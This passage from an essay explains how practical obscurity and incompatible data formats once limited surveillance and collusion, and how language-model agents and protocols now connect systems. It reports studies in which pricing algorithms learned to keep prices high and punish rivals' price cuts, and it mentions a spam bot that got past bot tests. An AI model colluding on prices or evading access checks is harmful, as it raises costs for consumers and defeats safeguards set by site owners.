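In government records, the obstacle was often the labour of finding and combining files. The US Supreme Court considered this obstacle in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The FBI held "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, summarising their arrests, charges and convictions. Journalists asked for the sheet of a man whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of the information was already public somewhere, but the Court ruled that the FBI could withhold the summary. It saw a vast difference between one computerised file and records that a person could assemble only by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country, and it called the protection this labour gave "practical obscurity".

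Practical obscurity is an example of what Surden calls a latent structural constraint. It works almost like an unwritten privacy right, but technology can remove it without a vote or a repealed law to alert people.

Justice Samuel Alito took a similar view in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case in which police tracked a car for four weeks with a device attached to it. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for a month had once taken a large team of officers, so police did it only in important investigations.

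One difficulty with Surden's argument is that not every inconvenience reflects something society wanted. The labour of searching courthouses also shielded corrupt officials from scrutiny by reporters, and dangerous employees from scrutiny by their employers. In *Reporters Committee*, the Court chose which of these effects to keep. It stopped outsiders from obtaining the summary through a freedom of information request but left the FBI free to compile and use it.

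Cost was less of a barrier for the government itself. In 1977 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare began Project Match, which compared state welfare rolls with federal payroll records to find employees who might be claiming benefits improperly. Agencies ran many more comparisons over the following decade, and Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The Act mainly covers matching programmes that check benefits or federal payrolls, and requires these to have a written agreement between the agencies and approval from a review board at each. Before cutting someone's benefits, an agency must generally verify the information independently, notify the person and give them time to contest it.

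The Act placed deliberate checks on file matching after cost had stopped limiting it. These checks are more selective than cost was, because an agency can still run a useful comparison but cannot cut off a payment merely because two files disagree. The Act has large gaps, however, including exemptions for some law enforcement and tax matching.

### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It required agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records and systems, as far as the law allowed, and to remove agency rules that obstructed sharing. It also called for access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

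Sharing data can save public money. In a trial that began before the order, the US Treasury used Social Security's full death records to prevent or recover $31 million in improper payments in five months.

The separation had also protected taxpayers' addresses. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a way for immigration officers to obtain them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement then requested records on about 1.28 million people, but most requests did not lead to a usable match, and the tax service returned addresses for about 47,000 people, fewer than 4 percent. In November 2025 a federal judge suspended the sharing, finding that it probably broke tax confidentiality law, and the litigation continued into 2026.

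Homeland Security also expanded SAVE, a service for checking immigration status. Officials had generally needed a person's immigration number to search it. After the changes in 2025, they could upload long lists of Social Security numbers, including those of people born in the United States, and several states used the service to check their voter rolls. SAVE and Social Security's database could now exchange data, but Social Security's files often still list naturalised citizens as foreigners, because the agency did not automatically learn that their status had changed since they applied for a number. Some county officials in Texas found that voters flagged by the service had already proved their citizenship.

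These events only partly fit Surden's account. Combining federal databases had been getting technically easier for decades, and by 2025 much of the remaining separation came from statutes, agency rules and habit. The order openly removed some of that separation. Congress did not vote on it, but opponents could read the order and sue the agencies.

### When incompatibility did the damage

Incompatible systems have also destroyed equipment and endangered people. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs on the ground used different units. Lockheed Martin's software reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but NASA's navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated each push by that factor. The spacecraft approached Mars at an altitude of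 about 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226, which was too low to survive.

The file's specification required metric units, so the two organisations had agreed on a format and one had not followed it. NASA's investigators also found that other errors in the file format had kept the navigators from using the data for the first four months of the flight. When programmers corrected the format in April 1999, the navigators began to use the wrong numbers. They noticed something odd within about a week but did not resolve it in time. The unreadable files had briefly kept out bad data, but someone might have found the mistake during those months if the files had been readable.

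CrowdStrike's failure had a similar cause. The company's new template defined 21 input fields, while the software on customers' computers supplied 20. When an update first used the twenty-first field, the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

When emergency services use incompatible systems, the usual problem is that messages don't arrive. On 11 September 2001, police helicopter crews warned over police radio that the North Tower of the World Trade Center might collapse. Fire department radios could not receive that channel, so the incompatibility blocked a warning that both departments would have wanted to share. Poor coordination between the departments also contributed, and many firefighters did receive an evacuation order by other means, so compatible radios would not have saved everyone.

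### Why some barriers held longer than others

The cases differ mainly in whether an intruder had to overcome the obstacle once or again for every target. Suppose that adapting a worm to a new type of computer and searching courthouse files for one person's record each take eight hours. The adapted worm can attack every computer of that type with no further work, but searching for 10,000 people takes 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. The search time hardly hinders someone with a grudge against one neighbour, but it rules out compiling a file on everyone in a city. Practical obscurity protected people best against harms that require linking a great many records.

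An adapter has to be written only once for each pair of data formats, and then it works for every record. Incompatible formats therefore protect a few large federal databases only weakly, since one adapter can make millions of files readable. They protect the records of three thousand county courthouses much better if each courthouse arranges its records differently, because each would need its own adapter. Software that can read any layout without a new adapter removes most of this protection.

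Luck largely determined how long such barriers lasted. Morris did not spend a few more hours on the Sun version of one attack. Concept used English macro commands, which Microsoft happened to have translated for other languages. County clerks kept paper files because that was how offices worked. Nobody involved was trying to protect anyone, so nobody had a reason to keep the barrier when something more convenient came along. The Matching Act, the ruling on rap sheets and randomised memory were defences chosen by people who had noticed a danger, and governments and companies can abandon them only by deciding to.

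## Did fixed formats stop automated systems from colluding?

Fixed formats have not reliably prevented collusion. The US government accused eight airlines of negotiating fares through the date and footnote fields of a shared database, and economists found that wireless companies used the last digits of their auction bids to warn off rivals. Pricing programs have also learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

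### How a fare database carried negotiations

In the late 1980s nearly every American airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which a group of airlines owned. ATP passed each day's changes to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) describes the format. Each record held a fare code, an amount, the ticket rules and the permitted routes. An airline could attach up to two footnotes, each labelled with a short code such as "A" or "32". A footnote could contain a first ticket date, when the fare was due to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it was due to end.

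According to the government, airlines could negotiate using only these fields. An airline that wanted higher fares on several routes filed them with a first ticket date two weeks away and gave them the same footnote code to show that they belonged together. A rival that agreed filed the same fares with the same date, while one that wanted a smaller rise or different routes filed its own version. The airlines kept postponing the date until all the significant competitors had filed matching fares, and then raised prices. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994) quotes a Continental employee as saying that "the actual new levels can be delayed again and again" until every carrier cooperated. Nobody could buy a ticket at a proposed fare, so an airline lost no customers while it waited for replies.

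The same document describes an exchange that began in April 1989, when American sold discount tickets on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago. Delta offered the discount on all its flights. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the version it preferred, which was restricted to two flights and had a first ticket date in the future. American then put the same low fares, with the same footnote code and last ticket date, on flights between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares early. For many travellers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as 138 dollars.

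The exchange was public in theory, but in practice almost no one except the airlines could follow it. Airlines ran programs that sorted all the changes by date and footnote code, while travel agents could look up only one route at a time and could not see the codes. The dates were of little use to customers because they were wrong 54 percent of the time.

The government said it had identified more than fifty agreements covering hundreds of routes. Its economic expert examined 29 of the 400 markets affected by one agreement and estimated that passengers there had overpaid by at least $11 million. Investigators put the harm from 1988 to 1992 at up to $1.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares*. No court tested either figure, because all eight airlines settled without admitting guilt.

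Nobody seems to have designed the format for collusion. When the government regulated fares, airlines had to file changes in advance for officials to review, and the pricing practices grew out of that system. Airlines later raised prices using a field that had once helped regulators control them. In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), a Department of Justice reply to a member of the public, an official cited the practices' regulatory origins as one reason for bringing a civil case, because those origins would have made criminal intent harder to prove.

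### Removing the fields

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. United and USAir accepted one version in 1992, and ATP and the other six airlines accepted a nearly identical one in 1994. The decree banned price-fixing in general and also restricted particular parts of the fare record.

| Part of the record | Possible use as a signal | Rule for the airlines |
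|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | Proposing a higher fare and a starting date | Banned |
| Last ticket date | Proposing the end of a discount | Allowed mainly for sales advertised to the public, or to match another airline's sale |
| Footnote code | Linking fares on different routes | No two codes for the same information, and no codes for empty footnotes |
| Tag, a code for processing fares in groups | Replacing footnote codes as a link | Hidden from other airlines |
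| Fare code | Addressing a rival by including its initials | Only the fare class and the terms of the ticket |
| The fare itself | Floating an increase beside a cheaper, otherwise identical ticket | Banned if its only purpose is to communicate plans |

ATP also had to stop showing airlines one another's changes before sending those changes to the reservation systems. Airlines could still distribute their current fares, and travel agents could still sell them. The rules inconvenienced some travellers. One wrote to the department that advance notice of lower fares had helped him choose when to fly. Officials replied that airlines could still publish different fares for different travel dates, as long as customers could buy them immediately.

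The most important change was that airlines now had to put a proposed fare on sale. The first airline to raise its price risked losing customers until the others followed, but this risk was small on weekends, when few people bought tickets. A travel magazine editor told the Los Angeles Times that airlines were filing increases on weekends and dropping them by Monday if their rivals had not followed.

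Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell during the investigation but rose after the settlement, and Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. Airlines may have found other signals or needed fewer of them. The government had argued that some coordination was inevitable in an industry where a few airlines served each route and could all see current fares.

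Direct but disputed evidence indicates that one airline moved to a different field. The Department of Justice had warned in 1992 that travel dates, which limit when a passenger can fly, could replace ticket dates. In 2004 it asked a court to hold American in contempt. According to the department's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American had published a fare that customers had to buy further in advance, but applied the stricter rule only to travel after a future date. That date meant little to customers, and it reduced the risk of losing them to airlines that had not adopted the rule.

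American Airlines paid $3 million. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) barred it for seven years from using travel dates to start or match a fare increase, but still allowed it to use them for seasons and holidays. The airline called the matter a "technical dispute" and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Breaking Travel News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*.

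The government raised the subject again in late 2023, at the trial over JetBlue's plan to buy Spirit Airlines. Air Freight News' *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion* describes an alleged practice called "flashing", in which an airline adds a fare to ATP's database and quickly cancels it. The government's economist testified that an airline that briefly cuts a price this way is telling a competitor to "back off and raise prices". In a February 2020 email, JetBlue employees planned to "flash American", which was charging less between Boston and Philadelphia. Their manager denied that they meant to send a signal about prices, but he had testified in an earlier case that pointing out a price difference "could be a reason" for adding and then cancelling a fare. The lawsuit concerned the merger, which the judge blocked in January 2024, so no airline faced a penalty for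 flashing.

If the allegation is right, an airline can signal using only an ordinary fare and the time it stays in the database. A rule against this would have to limit how quickly airlines can withdraw fares, which would also make mistakes harder to correct.

### Market numbers in auction bids

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use radio frequencies in the United States. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidding ran in rounds and stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids. After each round, the FCC published all the bids and the names of the bidders. A bid was a whole number of dollars, with no space for a comment. But many bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so companies could choose the last three digits at almost no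 cost.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe how USWest and McLeod competed for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the high bid of 287,000 dollars for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa. In round 59 USWest suddenly bid 313,378 dollars for Waterloo, and the last three digits indicated that Rochester was the reason. McLeod had to raise its bid by 58,000 dollars to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid 62,378 dollars for a licence McLeod held in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester.

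Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids by computer, checked the likely cases by hand and confirmed 37 episodes of retaliation. In 23 of them the retaliating company used market numbers as a code, and it soon won the licence it wanted in 12 of those (52 percent). In the other 14 it used no code and succeeded in 7 (50 percent). The numbers are small, and the researchers discarded some uncoded bids that worked at once because these might have been coincidences. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the code made a threat more effective. When two companies are fighting over one licence, either can usually understand a sudden bid on another without a code.

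Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly. They won 476 licences, covering about 40 percent of the spectrum by population. On licences open to companies of any size, they paid an average of 2.52 dollars per person covered, while other bidders paid 4.34 dollars. Part of the gap came from Sprint, which did not signal and paid 6.16 dollars. After adjusting for Sprint and for market differences such as population and income, the figures were 3.06 and 4.41 dollars. On licences reserved for smaller companies, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid nearly the same on average.

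These prices do not prove that signalling caused the discount, because the six companies may have differed from the rest in other ways. When Cramton and Schwartz looked only at licences won after successful retaliation, they estimated a loss of $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They suspect the true loss was larger, since a company that fears retaliation may never place the bid that would provoke it. They also stress that their evidence about the bidders' intentions is circumstantial.

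Cramton and Schwartz call this behaviour tacit collusion. If tacit collusion means coordinating without messages, the term fits only the uncoded retaliation, because a three-digit market number in a bid is a message.

### Free capacity

Free capacity measures the room for signalling in a format. It is the information, in bits, that a sender can still choose to convey within the format's rules. A free choice among N options carries log₂ N bits, so a choice between two options carries one bit. In the auction, the last three digits were free and had 1,000 combinations, or about 10 bits. Naming one of 493 markets takes about 9 bits, so three digits were just long enough.

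The FCC later replaced typed bids with a menu, a system known as click-box bidding. Bidders could typically choose from nine amounts, starting with the lowest permitted bid. A single bid with nine options could not identify one of the 493 markets. But three bids have 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, so companies that had agreed on a code could still identify any market.

The menu also made coded bids expensive. Before it, a company could send a signal by changing the last three digits of a bid, which altered the bid by at most 999 dollars. With the menu, suppose the high bid for a licence is 300,000 dollars and the nine options raise it by 10 to 90 percent, in steps of 10. A company that signals with the highest option commits itself to paying 240,000 dollars more than the lowest option would require. A rival could also misread the bid as a sign that the company really wants the licence.

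Reducing free capacity therefore makes signals slower, more expensive and harder to read, but it cannot remove them while bidders still have choices to make. Choosing one of 1,479 licences to bid on can convey about 10.5 bits, and the FCC could not take that choice away without abolishing the auction. Rivals also need very little capacity if the situation makes the rest of the meaning clear. For example, one bit is enough to answer yes or no to a proposal that both sides already understand.

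Free capacity is an upper limit on what a sender could convey, and ordinary use takes up much of it. In the 1996–97 auction, 1,551 bids ended in 1, probably because companies wanted to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. Free capacity also doesn't measure what a signal costs the sender, which may matter more. The 1994 decree made airlines offer customers the prices they filed in the fare database, though it did not greatly reduce the number of different prices they could file.

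### What happened after click-box bidding

Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared four large auctions that began between 1995 and 2008. They looked for jump bids, which exceed the lowest permitted amount by more than 5 percent and can intimidate rivals. In the first auction, where companies typed their own amounts, 4.3 percent of bids were jump bids. The share fell to about 1 percent in the auctions of 2000 and 2006, which both used menus of nine amounts. In 2008 it was 0.03 percent, but by then the FCC was offering at most three amounts for a licence, so companies had little opportunity to jump.

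Bidders could still retaliate when they had to choose their bids from a fixed menu. In the 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for a licence in Hawaii. In the next round, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Cavalier's licence in Columbia, Missouri, which it did not bid on at any other point in the auction. Cavalier recovered Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' identities until the auction ended, which made it hard to know whom to punish. Bajari and Yeo counted 136 apparent episodes of retaliation in 2006 and 78 in 2008. Under their strictest definition, the number fell from 38 to 17, and under their loosest, from 317 to 275.

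The results suggest that the new rules made collusion harder, which is how Bajari and Yeo interpret them. But the evidence is weak because the licences, companies and minimum prices also differed between auctions, and bidders may have switched to methods that are harder to detect. The four auctions did not include the 1996–97 auction, whose codes are well documented. Hiding names also differs from limiting bid amounts, because it removes information the receiver needs without restricting the sender's choices.

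### High prices without messages

Even a format with no room for hidden codes must let sellers state a price. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) tested whether simple programs could learn to collude through prices alone. It simulated two firms selling similar products over many rounds. Each firm's program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated profit from each possible price in each situation. The program usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table with the result.

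In each round, the two programs each chose one of 15 prices, a choice that could carry about 3.9 bits of information. They could see only the prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible situations (15 × 15), and each program kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. They exchanged no other information, and the researchers did not instruct them to cooperate.

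In the main experiment, the two programs' average profits ended up 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopoly would earn. The figure was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to high prices. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as members of a human cartel might, and had not simply failed to discover that undercutting was profitable.

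The first large study of real markets, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2020), examined German petrol stations, for which pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They treated a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed at about the same time. They estimated that adoption raised average profit margins by about 9 percent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

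German law already required fuel stations to report price changes almost immediately to a public database, so that drivers could compare them. Every station could therefore see its rivals' prices in a common format. Publishing prices can also help sellers. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual companies' prices for ready-mixed concrete. It hoped to strengthen competition, but average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year.

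Other economists have questioned how much the simulations reveal about real markets. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, although a company could train its program in a simulation first. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the Q-learning programs worked and found no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the result depends on what a program learns from each round. Programs that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged tended to keep prices high, but those that also calculated what other prices would have earned set much more competitive prices.

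The German study has a different weakness. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from how the stations behaved, so their conclusions depend on those inferences being correct. They also had to separate the software's effect from the reasons stations chose it, and used adoption decisions across each station's brand to do so. Still, if the software only helped each station predict demand, the difference between one adopter and two is hard to explain.

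By 2025 there was theoretical evidence that pricing programs can keep prices high without learning to punish each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, models one seller that uses a standard type of learning algorithm and another that chooses its best response to that algorithm. Prices can end up close to the monopoly level even though neither program makes threats. An investigator who looked only for punishment would miss such a case.

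Under American law, high prices still generally count as price-fixing only if competitors have an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, finding that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing software that competitors share, if they use it as part of an unlawful agreement or if someone coerces them into following its prices. It does not ban separately run programs from learning to match public prices. The debate has therefore moved from whether algorithms can learn to keep prices high to how often they do so outside simulations, and what a regulator could prohibit without banning sellers from reacting to one another.

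### Restricting a format or breaking the connection

The airlines and bidders shared a format, so these cases are better evidence about rigid formats than about incompatible ones. They show that a fixed list of fields does not prevent collusion among companies that already use it. Incompatible formats may still have prevented collusion among some other companies whose systems could not exchange data at all.

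A shared format can also make collusion easier. Because every airline identified routes, fares and dates in the same way, each could see what a rival was proposing and whether it had kept its side of a bargain, across thousands of routes. The format also let an airline send rivals a message by filing a future fare, without selling any tickets at that fare. A telephone call would have allowed a freer conversation but would not have produced a daily, sortable record of every airline's commitments.

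Incompatible fare systems might have hindered this, but probably not for long. The airlines already owned ATP together and paid for programs to analyse its data, so they could have afforded adapters. Travel agents would have suffered more, because they needed all the airlines' fares in one place. The decree removed the ticket dates but kept the connection, so it filtered messages by their content. Incompatibility blocks messages when the systems cost too much to connect, whatever the messages contain.

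That precision requires someone to know which field is causing harm and to keep watching after companies have adapted. The government needed a three-year investigation to understand the footnote codes, and its decree lasted only ten years. A company can also obey a rule about fields and still send the same signal through its prices. The simulated pricing programs did this without any intention to evade a rule.

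Regulators have continued to use this remedy. In November 2025 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The department had accused the company of helping landlords coordinate by pooling private data about their rents. Under the proposal, landlords could keep using the software, but it could not use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and RealPage could train its models only on private data at least twelve months old.

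## How do language models connect systems that share no format?

A language model can match the fields of one format to those of another, write an adapter, or use a website that a company built for its human customers. The builders' merchant in the earlier example could try any of these methods to order brass valves from the plumbing wholesaler.

### Matching fields, writing adapters and using websites

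Suppose the merchant's system produces an order for 400 of item BV10, needed by 03/05, which means 5 March. The wholesaler's system expects its own item code, a number of boxes and a date with the day first. To match the fields, a task known as schema mapping, the merchant's agent gives a model both formats and a few old records from each company. The model may be able to pair "quantity" with "qty_bx" from the names alone. A wholesaler's record dated 25/02 shows that the day comes first, because 25 can't be a month. The merchant's code BV10 has no visible connection to the wholesaler's code 40-117, so the model has to compare the product descriptions in the two catalogues. If the wholesaler sells two ten-millimetre brass valves with different threads, the descriptions may not show which one matches BV10.

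At twelve to a box, 400 valves fill 33 and a third boxes, and neither format specifies whether to round down to 33 boxes (396 valves) or up to 34 (408). Marro and Torr note that developers are assumed to know such unwritten business rules, while agents have to find them by trial and error, which takes time and makes the connection less reliable.

If the model forgets to swap the day and month, the wholesaler's software rejects any date after the twelfth of the month, because there are only twelve months. But 132 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year turn into a different valid date, so an order for 5 March becomes an order for 3 May with no error message.

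Once the model has matched the fields, it can convert each order itself or write an adapter to do so. The merchant can test the adapter on past orders. The adapter then runs without the model at almost no cost and converts identical orders the same way, but a change in the wholesaler's format can break it.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-based Interoperability* (Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models on converting farm data between formats without human help. It compared converting the data directly with writing code to convert it. In three of four versions of the task, the best model succeeded at least 99 percent of the time when converting directly and at least 89 percent of the time when writing code. The fourth version included a unit conversion. Every model failed it when converting directly, while the best model's code worked 75 percent of the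 time.

That model was small even by 2025 standards, so its scores understate what current models can do. The scores also cover only one kind of data. The unit conversion is still a warning, because the valve order also requires converting units. Even at a 99 percent success rate, a merchant who places 300 orders a year would have about three wrong orders.

Both approaches require the wholesaler to let outside software exchange data with its stock system. If the wholesaler has only a web shop, the merchant's agent can use that instead. It examines the page, as text or a screenshot, and chooses an action, such as typing "10 mm brass valve" into the search box. It then looks at the result and chooses the next action, until it has placed the order. Older automation scripts followed fixed steps, so a redesigned page could stop them.

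Researchers test this ability with WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of ordinary websites. An agent based on GPT-4 completed 14 percent of the tasks in 2023. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 58 percent for its own agent, compared with 78 percent for people, and models have improved greatly since then. Operating a website is slower than exchanging data directly, but the wholesaler doesn't need to build anything or even know that its customer is using an agent.

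### The argument for universal interoperability

Marro and Torr conclude that language models make interoperability both cheap and unavoidable. They describe universal interoperability, in which any two digital services could exchange data and use each other's functions through adapters supplied by AI. An agent would find out what a service offers and build the connection when needed, replacing weeks of engineering with a few prompts. A company can decline to offer an interface for other companies' software, but it still needs a website that customers can use, and Marro and Torr argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can.

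They welcome this mainly because it would weaken lock-in. They also expect it to help charities and local authorities, which often have old systems and little money to connect them, and to let a business switch automatically to another provider when one fails. Many of these connections are worth too little to justify an expensive adapter.

Marro and Torr also acknowledge serious risks. People who only watch an automated process become worse at stepping in when it fails, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in the 1980s. Small changes in a prompt or a web page can alter what an agent does. Companies may accumulate hundreds of generated adapters that nobody has reviewed, and an update to one service could set off failures in others. Harmful uses also become cheaper, and Marro and Torr mention AkiraBot, a spam program that posted messages on more than 80,000 websites and got past tests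 meant to exclude bots. But AkiraBot used a language model to write the messages, so it is weaker evidence that models made the websites easier to operate.

They regard these risks as manageable. Their proposals include signed documents listing which services an agent may use and how often, isolated environments for testing, and continuous monitoring.

They claim that universal interoperability is unavoidable, but they also agree that companies need to recover the cost of serving agents and that agents should respect the same fees, usage limits and contracts as human developers. If agents respect these terms, a company can keep an agent out by refusing permission. Universal interoperability is therefore unavoidable only where agents ignore such refusals or the law overrides them.

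### What agent protocols fix and what they leave open

An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for how agents find, address and message tools or other agents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools such as databases. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another. Both standardize details such as how a message identifies its recipient and type, but leave much of the content as free text.

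The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every tool to have a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. The wholesaler could offer a tool called "check_stock" that accepts an item code and a whole number. The merchant's agent reads the description to decide whether the tool is useful, and the wholesaler's server must check the inputs. An output schema is optional, so the server can answer with a sentence such as "34 boxes available, delivery on Thursday".

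The protocol also lets the server respond to an invalid input with an error message that describes the problem in words, for instance that a departure date must be in the future. The agent can then correct the date and try again, whereas a conventional program would usually fail at that point until a programmer fixed it. A fixed format is therefore less of an obstacle to a language model than to a conventional program.

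A2A has a looser structure. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists the four things it standardises:

- An agent card describes an agent's identity and abilities, and how to reach it and log in.
- A task is a unit of work with a recorded state, such as "working", "completed" or "rejected".
- A message can contain text, raw data, a link or structured data.
- An artifact is whatever the task produced.

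The agents do not see each other's tools, memory or plans. An agent with work to delegate chooses between other agents by reading the skills on their cards. Ghumare compares the examples listed there to "product copy". A wholesaler might therefore win orders by describing itself attractively, which it could not do in a format that accepted only item codes and prices.

KQML divided its messages in a similar way, but a receiving agent can now use a language model to interpret content that nobody specified in advance.

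The new envelopes can be incompatible with each other and with their own earlier versions. Version 1.0 of A2A came out in March 2026, and software written for version 0.3 cannot use an agent that supports only the new version. According to Ghumare, almost every guide to A2A written in 2025, including his own, now gets the fields wrong. The same kind of problem arises when a wholesaler adds a column to its nightly file, but an agent that can read the new A2A documentation may be able to fix the mismatch without a programmer.

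In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Downloads are a poor measure of connections because automated systems often install the same kit repeatedly. The figure is compatible with Reid and colleagues' finding that organisations ran many agents but seldom connected them on purpose.

#### Text as the interface

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) uses text itself as the interface. *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent joining a directory. The agent writes that it is running on a certain computer at port 1430, and the directory's language model turns this into a web address for its records. If the directory later stores the computer, port and protocol in separate fields, the agents that use it do not have to change.

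Plain language serves as the common standard in the earlier count of adapters, and a system with a language model already has its translator. No committee had to agree on the fields, as one would for a conventional standard.

Some agreement is still necessary. Verma and colleagues want standards bodies to specify the facts that each type of message must contain. To register, for example, an agent would have to state its address, the organisation that owns it and the provider of its security certificate. This is easier than agreeing on names and positions for the fields, but the standards bodies would still have to agree on what the facts mean, which is harder. Verma and colleagues also report that NLIP added little or no overhead and often registered agents faster than a conventional interface, but they give no figures.

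#### Formats that agents negotiate

Using a language model to read every message is wasteful when two companies exchange the same kind of order each night. Agora, a protocol that Marro and other researchers proposed in 2024, lets agents begin in plain language and then negotiate a fixed, written format for exchanges that become frequent. Their models write code to handle that format. The code then processes the routine messages, and the agents return to plain language only for something unusual.

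In the original test, a simulated network of 100 agents, Agora cut the cost of using the models to about a fifth of what it was with plain language alone. The prices and models date from 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The saving also depends on how repetitive the messages are. Suppose two models can handle a request in plain language for 4 cents, or spend 3 dollars negotiating a format and writing code that then costs almost nothing to run. The code pays for itself after 75 requests. That takes about eleven weeks for an order placed every night, but more than 37 years for a charity that asks about surplus stock twice a year.

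Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) compared nine protocols in active use in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*. Every protocol that connects agents to one another allows a mix of text and structured data, and two of the nine let agents negotiate formats while they are running. Sander and colleagues cite Agora's designers, who identified a trade-off in which a protocol cannot maximize versatility, efficiency and ease of adoption at once. They therefore expect several layers of protocols to coexist in the long run.

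Cost is therefore likely to bring back some fixed formats, even if nobody cares about safety. These would differ from the old ones because two agents could create one in minutes, without anyone needing to read it.

### Does ambiguity add up?

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has objected to agents communicating in natural language because it is ambiguous and misunderstandings compound as a message passes along a chain. For example, a builder's agent might tell the merchant's agent that it needs valves "for Friday". The merchant's agent asks the wholesaler to deliver "by Friday", and the wholesaler's agent asks its haulier to collect them on Friday. Each request is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before, but the valves arrive on Monday, three days late.

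If each hand-over preserves the meaning 98 percent of the time, and nobody corrects the errors, the meaning survives three hand-overs 94 percent of the time and ten hand-overs 82 percent. Under these assumptions, models good enough for a single connection may be too unreliable for a long chain.

The calculation assumes that no errors are corrected. But agents can ask what a phrase means, and Verma and colleagues recommend a systematic version of this. After storing an agent's details, the directory translates its record back into text and returns it to the agent, which compares it with what it meant. If this catches nine out of ten errors, the chance that a message is still correct after ten hand-overs rises from 82 to 98 percent.

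Such a check works well for a missing port number or a wrong quantity, but much less well when two companies use the same word differently, as with the "deadline" field in the earlier example. If one agent repeats the date and the other confirms it, the exchange doesn't reveal that the wholesaler means the dispatch date and the merchant means the arrival date. The agents would find the mistake only if one of them stated the definition.

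Fixed formats can also hide differences in meaning, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed, so this risk is not a reason to prefer them in general. But when people built adapters by hand, a programmer at one company often had to ask a programmer at the other what a field meant. Automatic translation cuts the cost of building adapters, but it can also remove that conversation. A model is likely to match two fields called "deadline" even if they mean different things, and the more obvious the match looks, the less likely anyone is to check it.

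This evidence only partly supports the premise that language models remove the work of connecting systems. A first connection now takes little effort, but where a connection has to be right every time, some of the work has moved from writing the adapter to checking it and dealing with the errors that get through.

### What still prevents a connection

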